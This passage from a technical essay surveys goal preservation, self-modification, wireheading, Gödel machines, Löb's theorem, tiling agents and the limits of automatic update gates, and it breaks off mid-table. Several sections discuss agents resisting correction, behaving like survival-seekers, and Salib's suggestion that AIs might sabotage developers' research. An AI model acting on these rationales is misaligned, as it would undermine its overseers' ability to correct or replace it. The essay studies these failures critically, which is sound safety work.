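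The argument that an agent would keep its goals applies to good and bad goals alike. If developers give an agent the right goal, it has its own reason to preserve that goal through any number of rewrites, as a safety proof by induction requires. But if they give it the wrong goal, it has the same reason to resist correction, because it would see the correction as tampering. Becoming more intelligent may not fix the goal either. If Anyone Builds It, in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, compares such an agent to a serial killer, who does not necessarily become kinder by becoming more intelligent and disciplined.

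### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised Omohundro's argument and found that it holds only for some agents. At every step in their model, an agent chooses an outward action, such as a chess move, and also whether and how to modify itself. In one version of the model, it can change its policy, the rule that determines its actions from everything that has happened so far. In the other, it can change its utility function, which in turn changes its behaviour.

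The agent's choice depends on how it values the future. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions even if it installs a new one. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the new policy will choose its actions.

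Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score of 1. Suppose that the agent has ten games left, gets 1 point for each win and wins 60 per cent of its games. After the swap it would have no reason to play well, and would win only 10 per cent. The three kinds of agent value the options as follows:

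| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of swapping it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10, because the new goal gives every game full marks | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6, because it expects to go on playing well | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1, because it foresees nine losses | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent ends up with one win on average where it could have had six. So does the ignorant agent, if it happens to choose the swap. Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of all three results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a goal that is always satisfied is optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. For a realistic agent, they prove that

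Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here *h* is the history so far, π₁ is the original policy and πₜ is the policy in use at step *t*. Q₁ is the expected future utility of an action, measured by the original utility function. The equation means that every later version chooses actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the first version would have chosen.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the present version makes the best possible choices, judged by the original goal. A successor that would choose worse in any situation that might come up has a lower expected value than one that wouldn't, so the present version doesn't install it. Any successor it does install therefore also makes the best possible choices, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own successor. The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier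 shown that at least one optimal agent doesn't modify itself. The newer theorem is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal agent of the realistic kind, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has. Before the change it still does what the goal requires, and afterwards it no longer has the goal. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and knows she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button to keep it. If she doesn't press it, she is choosing, while she still wants a blue wall, to make sure she never gets one.

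The reply seems right for any agent that judges the future by its present goal. Other critics suspected that the philosophers had in mind an agent that judges each moment by whatever goal it has at the time. This is the hedonistic agent, which would swap its goal for the easiest one available. One of the philosophers denied assuming such an agent. Either way, to keep its goals, an agent has to foresee what its changes will do and judge them by the goals it has now, which intelligence alone doesn't guarantee.

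### What the theorem leaves out

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes a perfect maximiser that knows what each change to itself will do. It also assumes that only the agent can alter its utility function, and that the outside world responds to the agent's outward actions but not to its changes to itself. This last assumption rules out Shulman's case, where the agent gains because its opponents notice its new desire for revenge. The model also lets the agent make any change at any time, which real systems can't do, but this makes the result stronger, since an agent that leaves its goals alone when it could change anything will also do so when it can change less.

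A realistic agent can still be a problem for its developers. Suppose they decide that the chess agent should let beginners win. The agent makes the same calculation as before and finds that it will win more games if it blocks the change. Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist correction in this way, and they describe two subtler failures. An agent that is supposed to learn what people want by updating its utility function would prefer to modify itself to stop learning. An agent that is supposed to learn about the world by occasionally trying actions that seem inferior would remove that habit. Developers have good reasons to add both features, but the features interfere with the agent's current goal.

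Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so which of the three agents it most resembles, if any, is an empirical question. Researchers have begun to measure how far models' behaviour drifts under repeated updates. Everitt and colleagues warned that an agent has an incentive to make the hedonistic swap if it is built to maximise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.

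### Agents that control their own inputs

An agent can also keep its goal perfectly and still stop doing its job. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving an agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them. The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out rewards. They considered four idealised agents, each with a different aim:

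| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| A goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Avoids relying on it, because invented observations teach it nothing about the world |

The reward-seeking agent will use the box if it is confident enough that the box exists, even if it isn't certain. If *r* is the average reward the agent expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box once its confidence passes 1/(2 − *r*), and possibly sooner. For an agent that expects 0.6, this threshold is about 71 per cent.

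Ring and Orseau then supposed that the outside world could also rewrite the agent's code. An agent that has set its own reward to the maximum can then lose that reward only if its program is changed. They argued that such an agent will behave exactly like one whose sole aim is to survive. Their argument covers a simple case, in which the only alternative program is one that gives itself no reward, and they call their results "statements" rather than theorems. But the reasoning plausibly applies more widely, and the outcome would be especially bad, because the agent would no longer do anything useful but would have a strong reason to stop people from changing it.

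None of these agents has changed its goal, so goal preservation doesn't prevent this behavior. Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine, which needs a proof before it rewrites itself, could use the box. Everitt and colleagues accept that their theorem has the same gap. The theorem shows that the chess agent won't replace its utility function, but the agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

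Omohundro thought that careful wording would solve the problem. A chess robot told to maximise the number in its win counter will raise the number without playing, so its goal should be to win games, which requires playing them. This advice is good but hard to follow, because an agent learns whether it has won only through its inputs. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI, but their argument supports only the narrower claim that such an agent won't deceive itself. An agent that values only knowledge has no particular reason to protect people while gathering it.

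### How small mistakes can grow

The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem never makes a mistake. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it makes small ones. They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choices always have an expected future utility within ε of the best available. They also assume that the agent discounts the future, so each step's utility counts for γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the agent can gain at most 1 at each step, its total future utility can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

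Suppose that an agent meets this standard at the start and can then modify itself freely. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step *t* the version in charge may be worse than the original, in expected future utility from that point on, by as much as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

They also show that the loss can come close to this limit. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The first version will accept any plan whose discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

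If γ = 0.9, the maximum total utility is 10, and an ε of 0.01 is a thousandth of that. The permitted loss grows to about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44, and the whole 10 after 66. Discounted back to the start, a complete collapse at step 66 is a loss of less than 0.01, so an agent whose first choice is 99.9 per cent as good as the best can still start a chain of successors that eventually collapses completely.

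Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really care that little about later steps, they lose almost nothing. But designers often discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and then the agent may sacrifice a future they care about.

Tětek and colleagues also studied three other imperfections: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and a discount rate that is too steep. The losses don't grow through self-modification, because an agent that optimises perfectly never installs a successor that it expects to do worse. With γ at 0.9, for example, an error of up to 0.01 in the utility function lowers total utility by at most 0.2 out of 10, however often the agent rewrites itself. A large error in the goal would still be disastrous, even before the agent rewrote itself.

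These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly. They also assume that nobody outside can correct the agent. Their theorem guarantees the quality of the agent's choice only at the start. If something outside the agent could keep each later version within ε of the best choice too, the loss would never exceed ε. This is a good reason to check every round of changes instead of relying on the first version's judgement, though that would require some way of knowing how good the best choice is.

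### Salib's case that an AI would refuse to improve itself

In all these models, the agent gets exactly the successor it chooses. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a real AI would lack this control because, like its human developers, it wouldn't know how to give a more capable system the goals it wants. If it cares about its own goals, it therefore has a reason not to build a successor at all. Salib thus uses Omohundro's argument to dispute the usual conclusion that AI systems will want to improve themselves.

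An AI could try to solve the problem by training its successor on the same objective that its developers used to train it. Salib replies that AI systems often learn goals that only coincided with the objective during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in an environment that always had more chests than keys. They then moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

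An AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trains a successor on the original objective, the successor may discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but it fails by the first AI's standard. The first AI can't simply copy its real goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

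Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing this danger, improving itself, and giving a successor goals it chooses. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can do frontier AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

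### Systems without stable goals, safe changes and developers' orders

Salib's argument applies only to an AI that has lasting goals and understands that a successor might not share them. A hedonistic agent would welcome new goals if they were easier to satisfy, and an ignorant agent wouldn't see the danger. A coding agent that rewrites its own tools because its instructions tell it to may never consider the question. Salib sets aside systems with no model of their own goals, though he calls their use in AI research "a serious danger". This makes the argument easier to defend but much less reassuring, because such systems could do a lot of that research. If cautious systems hold back from rewriting themselves, the ones that improve fastest will be those that don't try to preserve their goals.

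An AI might also find improvements that don't put its goals at risk. It could run copies of itself, move to faster hardware, or make one small change at a time and test the result. Salib replies that copies may compete with one another. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so an AI trained to bend metal may come to want to do the bending itself, which would make a copy with the same kind of goal a rival. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intend. Salib also thinks that running much faster could itself give an AI new priorities, and that people might notice if it built a chip factory to get faster hardware.

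These replies show that copying and faster hardware carry some risk, but not that the risk would usually outweigh the benefit. An AI whose goal is for more metal to be bent, no matter by whom, gains from every copy. It could also delete each copy at the end of a task, before the copy's goals had much time to drift. It doesn't need its own factory if it can rent computers or make its code more efficient. If progress can accelerate by adding automated researchers, as in Ord's "labour explosion", even these modest improvements could matter a great deal.

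Small changes are a harder case. Replying as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib doubted that an AI could foresee a change in its values in time to stop it, unless it could already interpret its own workings. Once its values had changed, it wouldn't want to change them back. An AI could test a modified copy while the original stayed in control, but the copy might behave well only during the test, a problem human developers already face. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* suggests that an AI could also build a successor with a more readable design. Even then, a logical difficulty called the Löbian obstacle might prevent it from proving that the successor's reasoning was trustworthy.

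The AI may not need that much certainty. If its developers are about to replace it anyway, refusing to improve itself won't protect its goals. Suppose its goals have a 10 per cent chance of surviving if it does nothing and a 50 per cent chance if it builds its own successor. Building the successor is then the better bet. Salib recognises that AIs would have reason to fear replacement, but treats this as a motive for them to slow down human research.

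The most serious weakness in Salib's argument is that developers can order the improvement. Today, people usually decide that a model should be improved and set up the process. Salib accepts that people might push AI past human level without any AI wanting it, and suggests that a few capable AIs might work together to prevent this by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. Salib presents this as a way AIs might save people from themselves. But an AI that secretly sabotages its developers is already out of their control, which is itself a danger.

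Developers would also treat an AI's reluctance to improve itself as a fault and try to train it away. If they succeeded, the system would work on its successor without regard to whether its own goals survived. It would be easier to correct than the agent Omohundro described, but it would have no reason of its own to keep a good goal, so people would have to check that each new version still had it.

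## Whether an agent can prove that its successor is safe

An agent that wanted to keep its goals could refuse to install any successor until it had proved that successor acceptable. For safety to follow by induction, each proof would also have to cover any further successors that the new agent might approve. Finding such proofs could take an extremely long time. Even if the agent could find them quickly, a theorem of logic limits which successors it could approve.

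### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for such an agent is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with four parts:

- a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program;
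- a utility function, which puts a value on the machine's future, such as the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime;
- a set of axioms, which describe the hardware, the starting code, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment;
- a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are useful.

A program can contain a full description of itself, just as a program can print its own text.

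The proof searcher tries out many small programs, each of which writes a candidate rewrite and builds a proof line by line. A new line can only be an axiom, the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or a record of what the machine's memory now contains. This keeps faulty steps out of the proof, so the machine doesn't need a separate check. It runs the rewrite once a proof ends in a statement of this form, where *u* is expected utility and *t* is a moment shortly ahead:

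u(switch to the rewrite at t) > u(keep the present code at t)

A machine that keeps its present code continues to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. If keeping the code is worth 100 units of expected reward, a rewrite worth 110 qualifies. But if the searcher is likely to find something much better soon, keeping the code might be worth 125, and the machine should reject the rewrite.

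Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes "globally optimal". This means only that making the rewrite now is better than waiting, given the utility function, the axioms and the original proof searcher. He also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction.

The Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement scores higher under the current one, so it resembles the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. But the design gives the proof searcher no special protection. Schmidhuber notes that if the best strategy is to repeat one simple action forever, the machine may delete the searcher along with most of its other software. Developers who wanted the machine to keep checking its changes would have to make that part of its goal.

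### Why nobody has built a full version

The proof searcher divides its time among the small programs, giving much less to longer ones. Schmidhuber proves that the total search time is at most a constant multiple of the time the right program needs, but the constant is enormous. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular 20-instruction program gets about 1/10²⁰ of the search time. Even if that program needed only a thousand steps to write its proof, a computer performing a billion steps per second would take roughly three million years to finish the proof.

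The machine can rewrite the searcher to make it faster, but it has to find the first such rewrite with the original, slow searcher. This may be easy in artificial cases. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that earns reward by pressing a lever, with a problem solver that starts with a very long set-up phase. A short proof could show that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing. Useful rewrites of a complicated program may not have such short proofs, and good methods for guiding the search would help only if the designers could also write accurate axioms about the environment. Schmidhuber ends by asking which theorems designers should supply at the start to make a practical machine possible.

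Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, because there are limits on what any program can decide about other programs. Schmidhuber replies that humans couldn't do much about those rewrites either. He is right that humans couldn't prove them useful, but engineers often adopt a change because it worked in tests. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent named after the Gödel machine, works this way.

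### From a safe action to a safe successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a logical obstacle that a faster proof searcher wouldn't overcome. Fallenstein raised the same obstacle in the debate with Steinhardt.

Let *T* be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of inference that is at least strong enough for basic arithmetic. Suppose that an agent takes an action only if *T* proves the action safe. It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. The agent reasons as follows:

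1. Building the successor is an action, so I need a proof in *T* that it is safe.
2. It is safe only if everything the successor does will be safe.
3. I can see from the successor's code that it will take an action only if *T* proves that action safe.
4. If *T* proves an action safe, the action is safe.
5. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The problem is in step 4. People who rely on *T* assume that what it proves is true, but this agent may use only what *T* proves. *T* itself would therefore have to prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ that one of the successor's possible actions is safe. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible in almost every case that matters.

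### Löb's theorem

Let □φ stand for "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem is then:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

*T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. If *T* could prove this conditional for every φ, it could prove every statement, including that 0 = 1 and that every possible action is safe.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, and which *T* proves equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Assume that *T* proves □φ → φ. Then:

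1. If *T* proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If *T* proves ψ, it can also verify that it does, so it proves □ψ.
3. From these two results, *T* proves φ. So if *T* proves ψ, it proves φ. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Combining this with the assumption, *T* proves □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
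6. From steps 4 and 5, *T* proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction. If *T* could prove that it never proves a contradiction, it would prove one.

Because of the theorem, the agent can justify step 4 only for actions it could prove safe itself. If the successor had just three possible actions, the agent could check each of them and wouldn't need step 4. But people want successors that can handle situations their predecessors never analysed. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) studies a miniature case, a program that accepts only successors it can prove safe. The program can't prove itself safe, so it would have to reject even an exact copy of itself. A small change to the program lets it accept such a copy.

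The obstacle remains for agents with limited memory and time, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to agents that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. It probably affects the Gödel machine too. If a rewrite only speeds up the problem solver, the machine may be able to prove its benefits directly. But if a rewrite is useful mainly because it leads to later rewrites, the machine has to establish that those will be good, and its only evidence is that it will have proved that they are.

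### Weaker and weaker successors

People trust their own reasoning without having proved it sound, and an AI might do the same. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent which believes its logic is sound can accept proofs from any other agent that uses the same logic. One reply is that an agent which uses a logic *L* and also assumes that *L* is sound is really using a stronger system, *L′*. Such an agent can trust a successor that uses *L*, but not one that uses *L′*. The belief is reasonable, but an agent that has to prove its successors safe can't give them the same belief.

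The simplest repair is to give each successor a weaker system. The sequence begins with a basic system T₀. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ includes the assumption that T₉₉ is sound. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

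Designers can start with far more than a hundred levels. They can also combine all the numbered systems into one and let the first agent choose any level for its successor. But the chain still ends after a finite number of rewrites. Each successor also uses a weaker mathematical system than its predecessor, although the purpose of rewriting was to make the agent more capable.

Another repair avoids an explicit countdown by replacing the numbered level with an unspecified whole number, κ (kappa). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called it parametric polymorphism, a programming term for code that works with many types of data. The agent tries to prove that its actions are safe for the next κ steps. A special axiom lets it conclude that a statement is true of κ − 1 if κ is above zero and its own system proves the statement about κ. This conclusion is slightly weaker than what the system proved, so Löb's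 theorem doesn't apply.

Suppose the agent uses one step to build a successor that will act only if it can prove its action safe for κ steps. The agent can conclude that the successor's actions will be safe for at least κ − 1 steps, and the building step brings the total back to κ. The successor reasons in the same system, so it can approve its own successor in the same way.

The drawback is that the agent can reason only about goals that it can express over a limited number of steps. It can prove that nothing will go wrong in the next κ steps, but it can't itself conclude that nothing will ever go wrong. Its trust also still falls by one with each rewrite, although there is no known point at which it runs out.

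### The procrastination paradox

It would be simpler if each version in an endless series could fully trust the next. Yudkowsky showed how this can go wrong, using the example of an agent that must press a button at some point, no matter when. Each version presses the button unless it can prove that a later version will.

Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or leave it alone because it has proved that some later version will press it. If tomorrow's version's proofs are reliable, someone will press the button either way, so today's version leaves it alone. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and each version has proved something false.

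A scheme for endless trust therefore has to block this argument. Safety properties such as "never open the valve" are easier to handle than goals such as "press the button eventually". If a version opens the valve, it does so at a definite time, so the mistake can be traced to that version. With the button, each decision to wait looks harmless. A scheme could limit endless trust to "never" statements, but the agent would then need another way to ensure that its successors finish their tasks.

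Moser and colleagues describe the aim of this research as reasoning about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism". The countdown is conservative because it eventually stops the agent from improving, while the agent that never presses the button trusts its own proofs too much.

### Using probability instead of proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those same probabilities. They gave it a reflection principle. For any statement φ and any fractions *a* and *b*:

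If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.699 and 0.701, or within any narrower range around 0.7, but it needn't be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This small gap avoids the usual paradox. Let *L* be the sentence "the probability of *L* is less than 0.5". If the system gave *L* a probability below 0.5, it would give that fact a probability of 1. *L* states that same fact, so *L* would also need a probability of 1, which is a contradiction. If the system gave *L* a probability above 0.5, *L* would need a probability of 0, which is also a contradiction. The system must therefore give *L* a probability of exactly 0.5, and so it gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that *L*'s probability is below 0.5.

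Christiano and colleagues proved that a consistent assignment of probabilities with this property exists, but their proof doesn't show how to compute it. An agent that used the logic could have almost complete knowledge of its own beliefs, which is much more than Löb's theorem allows for a system that relies on proofs. But Fallenstein later found that the procrastination paradox returns, so the logic didn't solve the problem of trusting an endless chain of successors.

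### Successors too complex to predict

Even if logic allowed an agent to trust its successor's proofs, the agent couldn't work through everything the successor might do. In 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reasoning about an agent too intelligent to predict in detail "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician who found it hard to write about characters more intelligent than himself. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves, because anyone who could would play just as well, but can still predict that the champion will win.

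An agent in the same position has to trust its successor for general reasons, such as the goal the successor pursues and how it chooses its actions. This rules out some easy ways around the Löbian obstacle. To check the successor's response to every situation it could face, the agent would have to do the successor's reasoning in advance. Steinhardt's finite list of moves could work for a simple controller, but not easily for a system that will invent plans its designer never considered.

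Fallenstein and Soares used formal logic because it is the clearest model of highly reliable reasoning, though they didn't expect a real AI to act only on proofs. Real systems may therefore still be able to trust their successors despite the failure in this model. But the failure does show that "the successor uses the same careful reasoning as I do" is a weaker justification than it seems.

### Demski's tiling theorems

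More recent work has replaced proof with expected utility. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify that other agent, given the chance. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes this research programme, says that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent and a successor that both have them will avoid changing them through self-modification, so that the properties repeat from one version to the next, like tiles on a floor.

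This kind of trust depends on how the agent makes decisions as well as on its logic. Demski and colleagues give the example of a perfect predictor that tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite its later self to pay.

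Updateless decision theory, or UDT, removes this reason for rewriting. The agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in, so it pays. In a later version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a policy in advance, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that results depend only on what it does and not on how its code produces that behaviour. The proof is short because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation at the start. It reveals little about trust, since later versions of the agent do no thinking of their own.

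The earlier version, UDT 1.0, is more realistic because the agent makes each choice when it comes up. But its choices may not fit together. Suppose the agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice wiped in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it treats the two choices as independent and thinks the other one is more than two-thirds likely to be red, pressing red has the higher expected value. The agent may then press red twice and get $5 instead of $10.

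Demski and colleagues get around this by assuming that such failures don't occur. They then prove that for every self-modifying action *m*,

E(u | m) ≤ max E(u | a)

where *E* is expected utility and the maximum is over all ordinary actions *a*. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer changing itself. It doesn't know in advance what it will choose later, only how it will choose, which is the kind of trust that Fallenstein and Soares were looking for.

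The theorem assumes that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't force any further self-modification. This excludes the long chains of self-modification that worry people most. The theorem also assumes that the agent either knows how good its later choice will be or overestimates it. Demski and colleagues compare such knowledge to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call their results "mathematical sketches" and admit that these assumptions are unrealistic.

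Even without these problems, the theorem would show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer changing its code to keeping it, so the agent might be indifferent between the two. The theorem could also apply to an agent with a terrible goal.

Demski continued this work in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), which describes an attempt to strengthen the theorems by letting different instances of the agent communicate. In *Coherent Care*, which refers to two papers so far, Demski is still trying to settle on an achievable next theorem. Demski also considers it a drawback of UDT that the agent has to bring its own prior (the probabilities it starts with before it observes anything). This is especially awkward when two agents describe the world in different terms, as people and AI systems may.

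### Approximate knowledge of later choices

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a paper from 2026, replaces the assumption that the agent knows exactly how good its later choices will be. It allows three kinds of error. The agent may misjudge the value of a later choice, fail to see how two choices fit together, or be wrong about how it will decide. If ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the limits on these errors, the theorem becomes:

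E(u | m) ≤ max E(u | a) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

The errors add rather than multiply. If they are at most 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, the agent might prefer a self-modification to its best ordinary action, but by at most 0.04.

The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly makes choices and learns from the rewards. Under further conditions, the average error over all rounds approaches zero, and so does the agent's average preference for modifying itself. This improves on assuming perfect knowledge, but the average error can approach zero even if the agent never stops making serious mistakes. For example, an agent that made a large error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make a thousand errors in the first million rounds, and its average error would still approach zero. This might be acceptable if the agent were choosing advertisements, but not if one bad rewrite could remove its safeguards.

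One of the conditions is that the agent's choice in one situation doesn't change the probabilities of what it will do in another. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on a later choice, and action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better whatever the later choice is. But if the condition fails, so that choosing A guarantees the worse later choice and choosing B guarantees the better one, then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8.

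*Tiling Without Omniscience* offers two ways to drop this condition. The agent can settle for a limited kind of optimality, using a condition that it can check for itself, or it can commit to exploring its environment. Exploration helps the agent find the best action, but may be dangerous if some actions do permanent damage. An agent that is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense might also stop exploring.

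Designers could also settle for a weaker guarantee, in which each system trusts its successors only approximately and for a limited number of rewrites. This would avoid much of the difficulty. A chain of a thousand systems, each of which assumes that the next is sound, is enough for a thousand rewrites. If each rewrite also adds a small loss, the total loss only has to stay small.

This seems the most practical of the repairs, because developers rarely need a guarantee that lasts forever. But they would have to decide what happens when the period ends. The system could stop changing itself, or people could examine the latest version and start a new period. If they renewed its permission without examining it, they would again be trusting an endless chain of versions.

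### A core that never changes

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to keep part of the system fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* accepts that research on the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence, but thinks it makes the task much harder. The commenter would rather assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. The AI could then learn a great deal and become very powerful while its learning procedure stayed the same, which might make it easier to show that the AI will end up with desirable properties.

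The same idea works for an agent that relies on proofs. Its designers could install a small program that checks every proposed change or action against a fixed set of axioms. The designers would have to trust the axioms, but the agent wouldn't need to prove them sound. It also wouldn't need to prove in advance that all its successor's actions will be safe, because the checker would examine each one when it came up.

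The drawbacks of keeping part of the system fixed depend on how much is fixed. If the learning algorithm is fixed, the AI can't be recursively self-improving in Pu and colleagues' strict sense, and any flaw in the algorithm remains. Keeping the whole proof searcher fixed could also make the system much slower. Schmidhuber wanted the Gödel machine to be able to rewrite its searcher because earlier designs with fixed searchers were slower than necessary by factors typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

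Keeping only the checker and its axioms fixed restricts the AI much less. The AI can still look for better ways to find proofs, and it can improve how it generates and selects changes, as in Pu and colleagues' example, where the acceptance criteria stay fixed. But it can't adopt stronger axioms, correct a mistake in the safety property or accept a change that has good evidence but no proof. People would have to make those changes from outside.

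The checker also has to stay in control of everything the AI does. Before the AI can build a separate machine that acts without consulting the checker, the checker needs a proof that all the machine's later actions will be safe. If the machine chooses those actions by relying on proofs from the same axioms, the Löbian obstacle returns.

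## What an automatic check on updates cannot guarantee

If the checker never changes, an agent no longer has to trust its own reasoning, but the checker can still be wrong. Computability theory, the study of what programs can work out, shows that every automatic checker has limits, whether it relies on proofs, tests or a reward model. A faster computer with more memory doesn't remove these limits.

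### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine in every case whether a given program has it. A behavioural property is one that depends only on what a program outputs for each input and whether it ever finishes. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, some of which are easy to check, such as whether the program has fewer than a thousand lines.

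No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever open a certain valve. Suppose one could. Given any program A that has nothing to do with valves, we could write a program B that runs A to the end and then opens the valve. B opens the valve exactly when A finishes, so checking B would reveal whether A ever finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every A, which is known as the halting problem. Running B and watching the valve isn't enough either, because if the valve is still closed after a year, B might open it the next day.

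*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether an AI system is aligned, and proposes a special case, machines that are certain to halt. Anyone can find out how such a machine responds to a particular input by running it, but they can't test every input this way if there are infinitely many.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses a similar argument to show that no program, including the AI itself, can certify general intelligence both soundly and completely. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement schemes are ill-posed if they rely on an AI certifying its own generality. But a system can improve without certifying its generality, since its gate only has to compare two versions.

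### A candidate that defeats its gate

Comparing two versions is just as hard in the worst case. A sound gate accepts only improvements, and a complete gate accepts every improvement. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be both.

Their proof uses a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current program, *p*, outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate, *q*, contains a copy of the gate and works as follows:

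1. Run the gate to find out whether it accepts *q* as a replacement for *p*.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

Either decision is then a mistake:

| Gate's decision | Output of *q* | True score of *q* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0, no better than *p* | The gate isn't sound |
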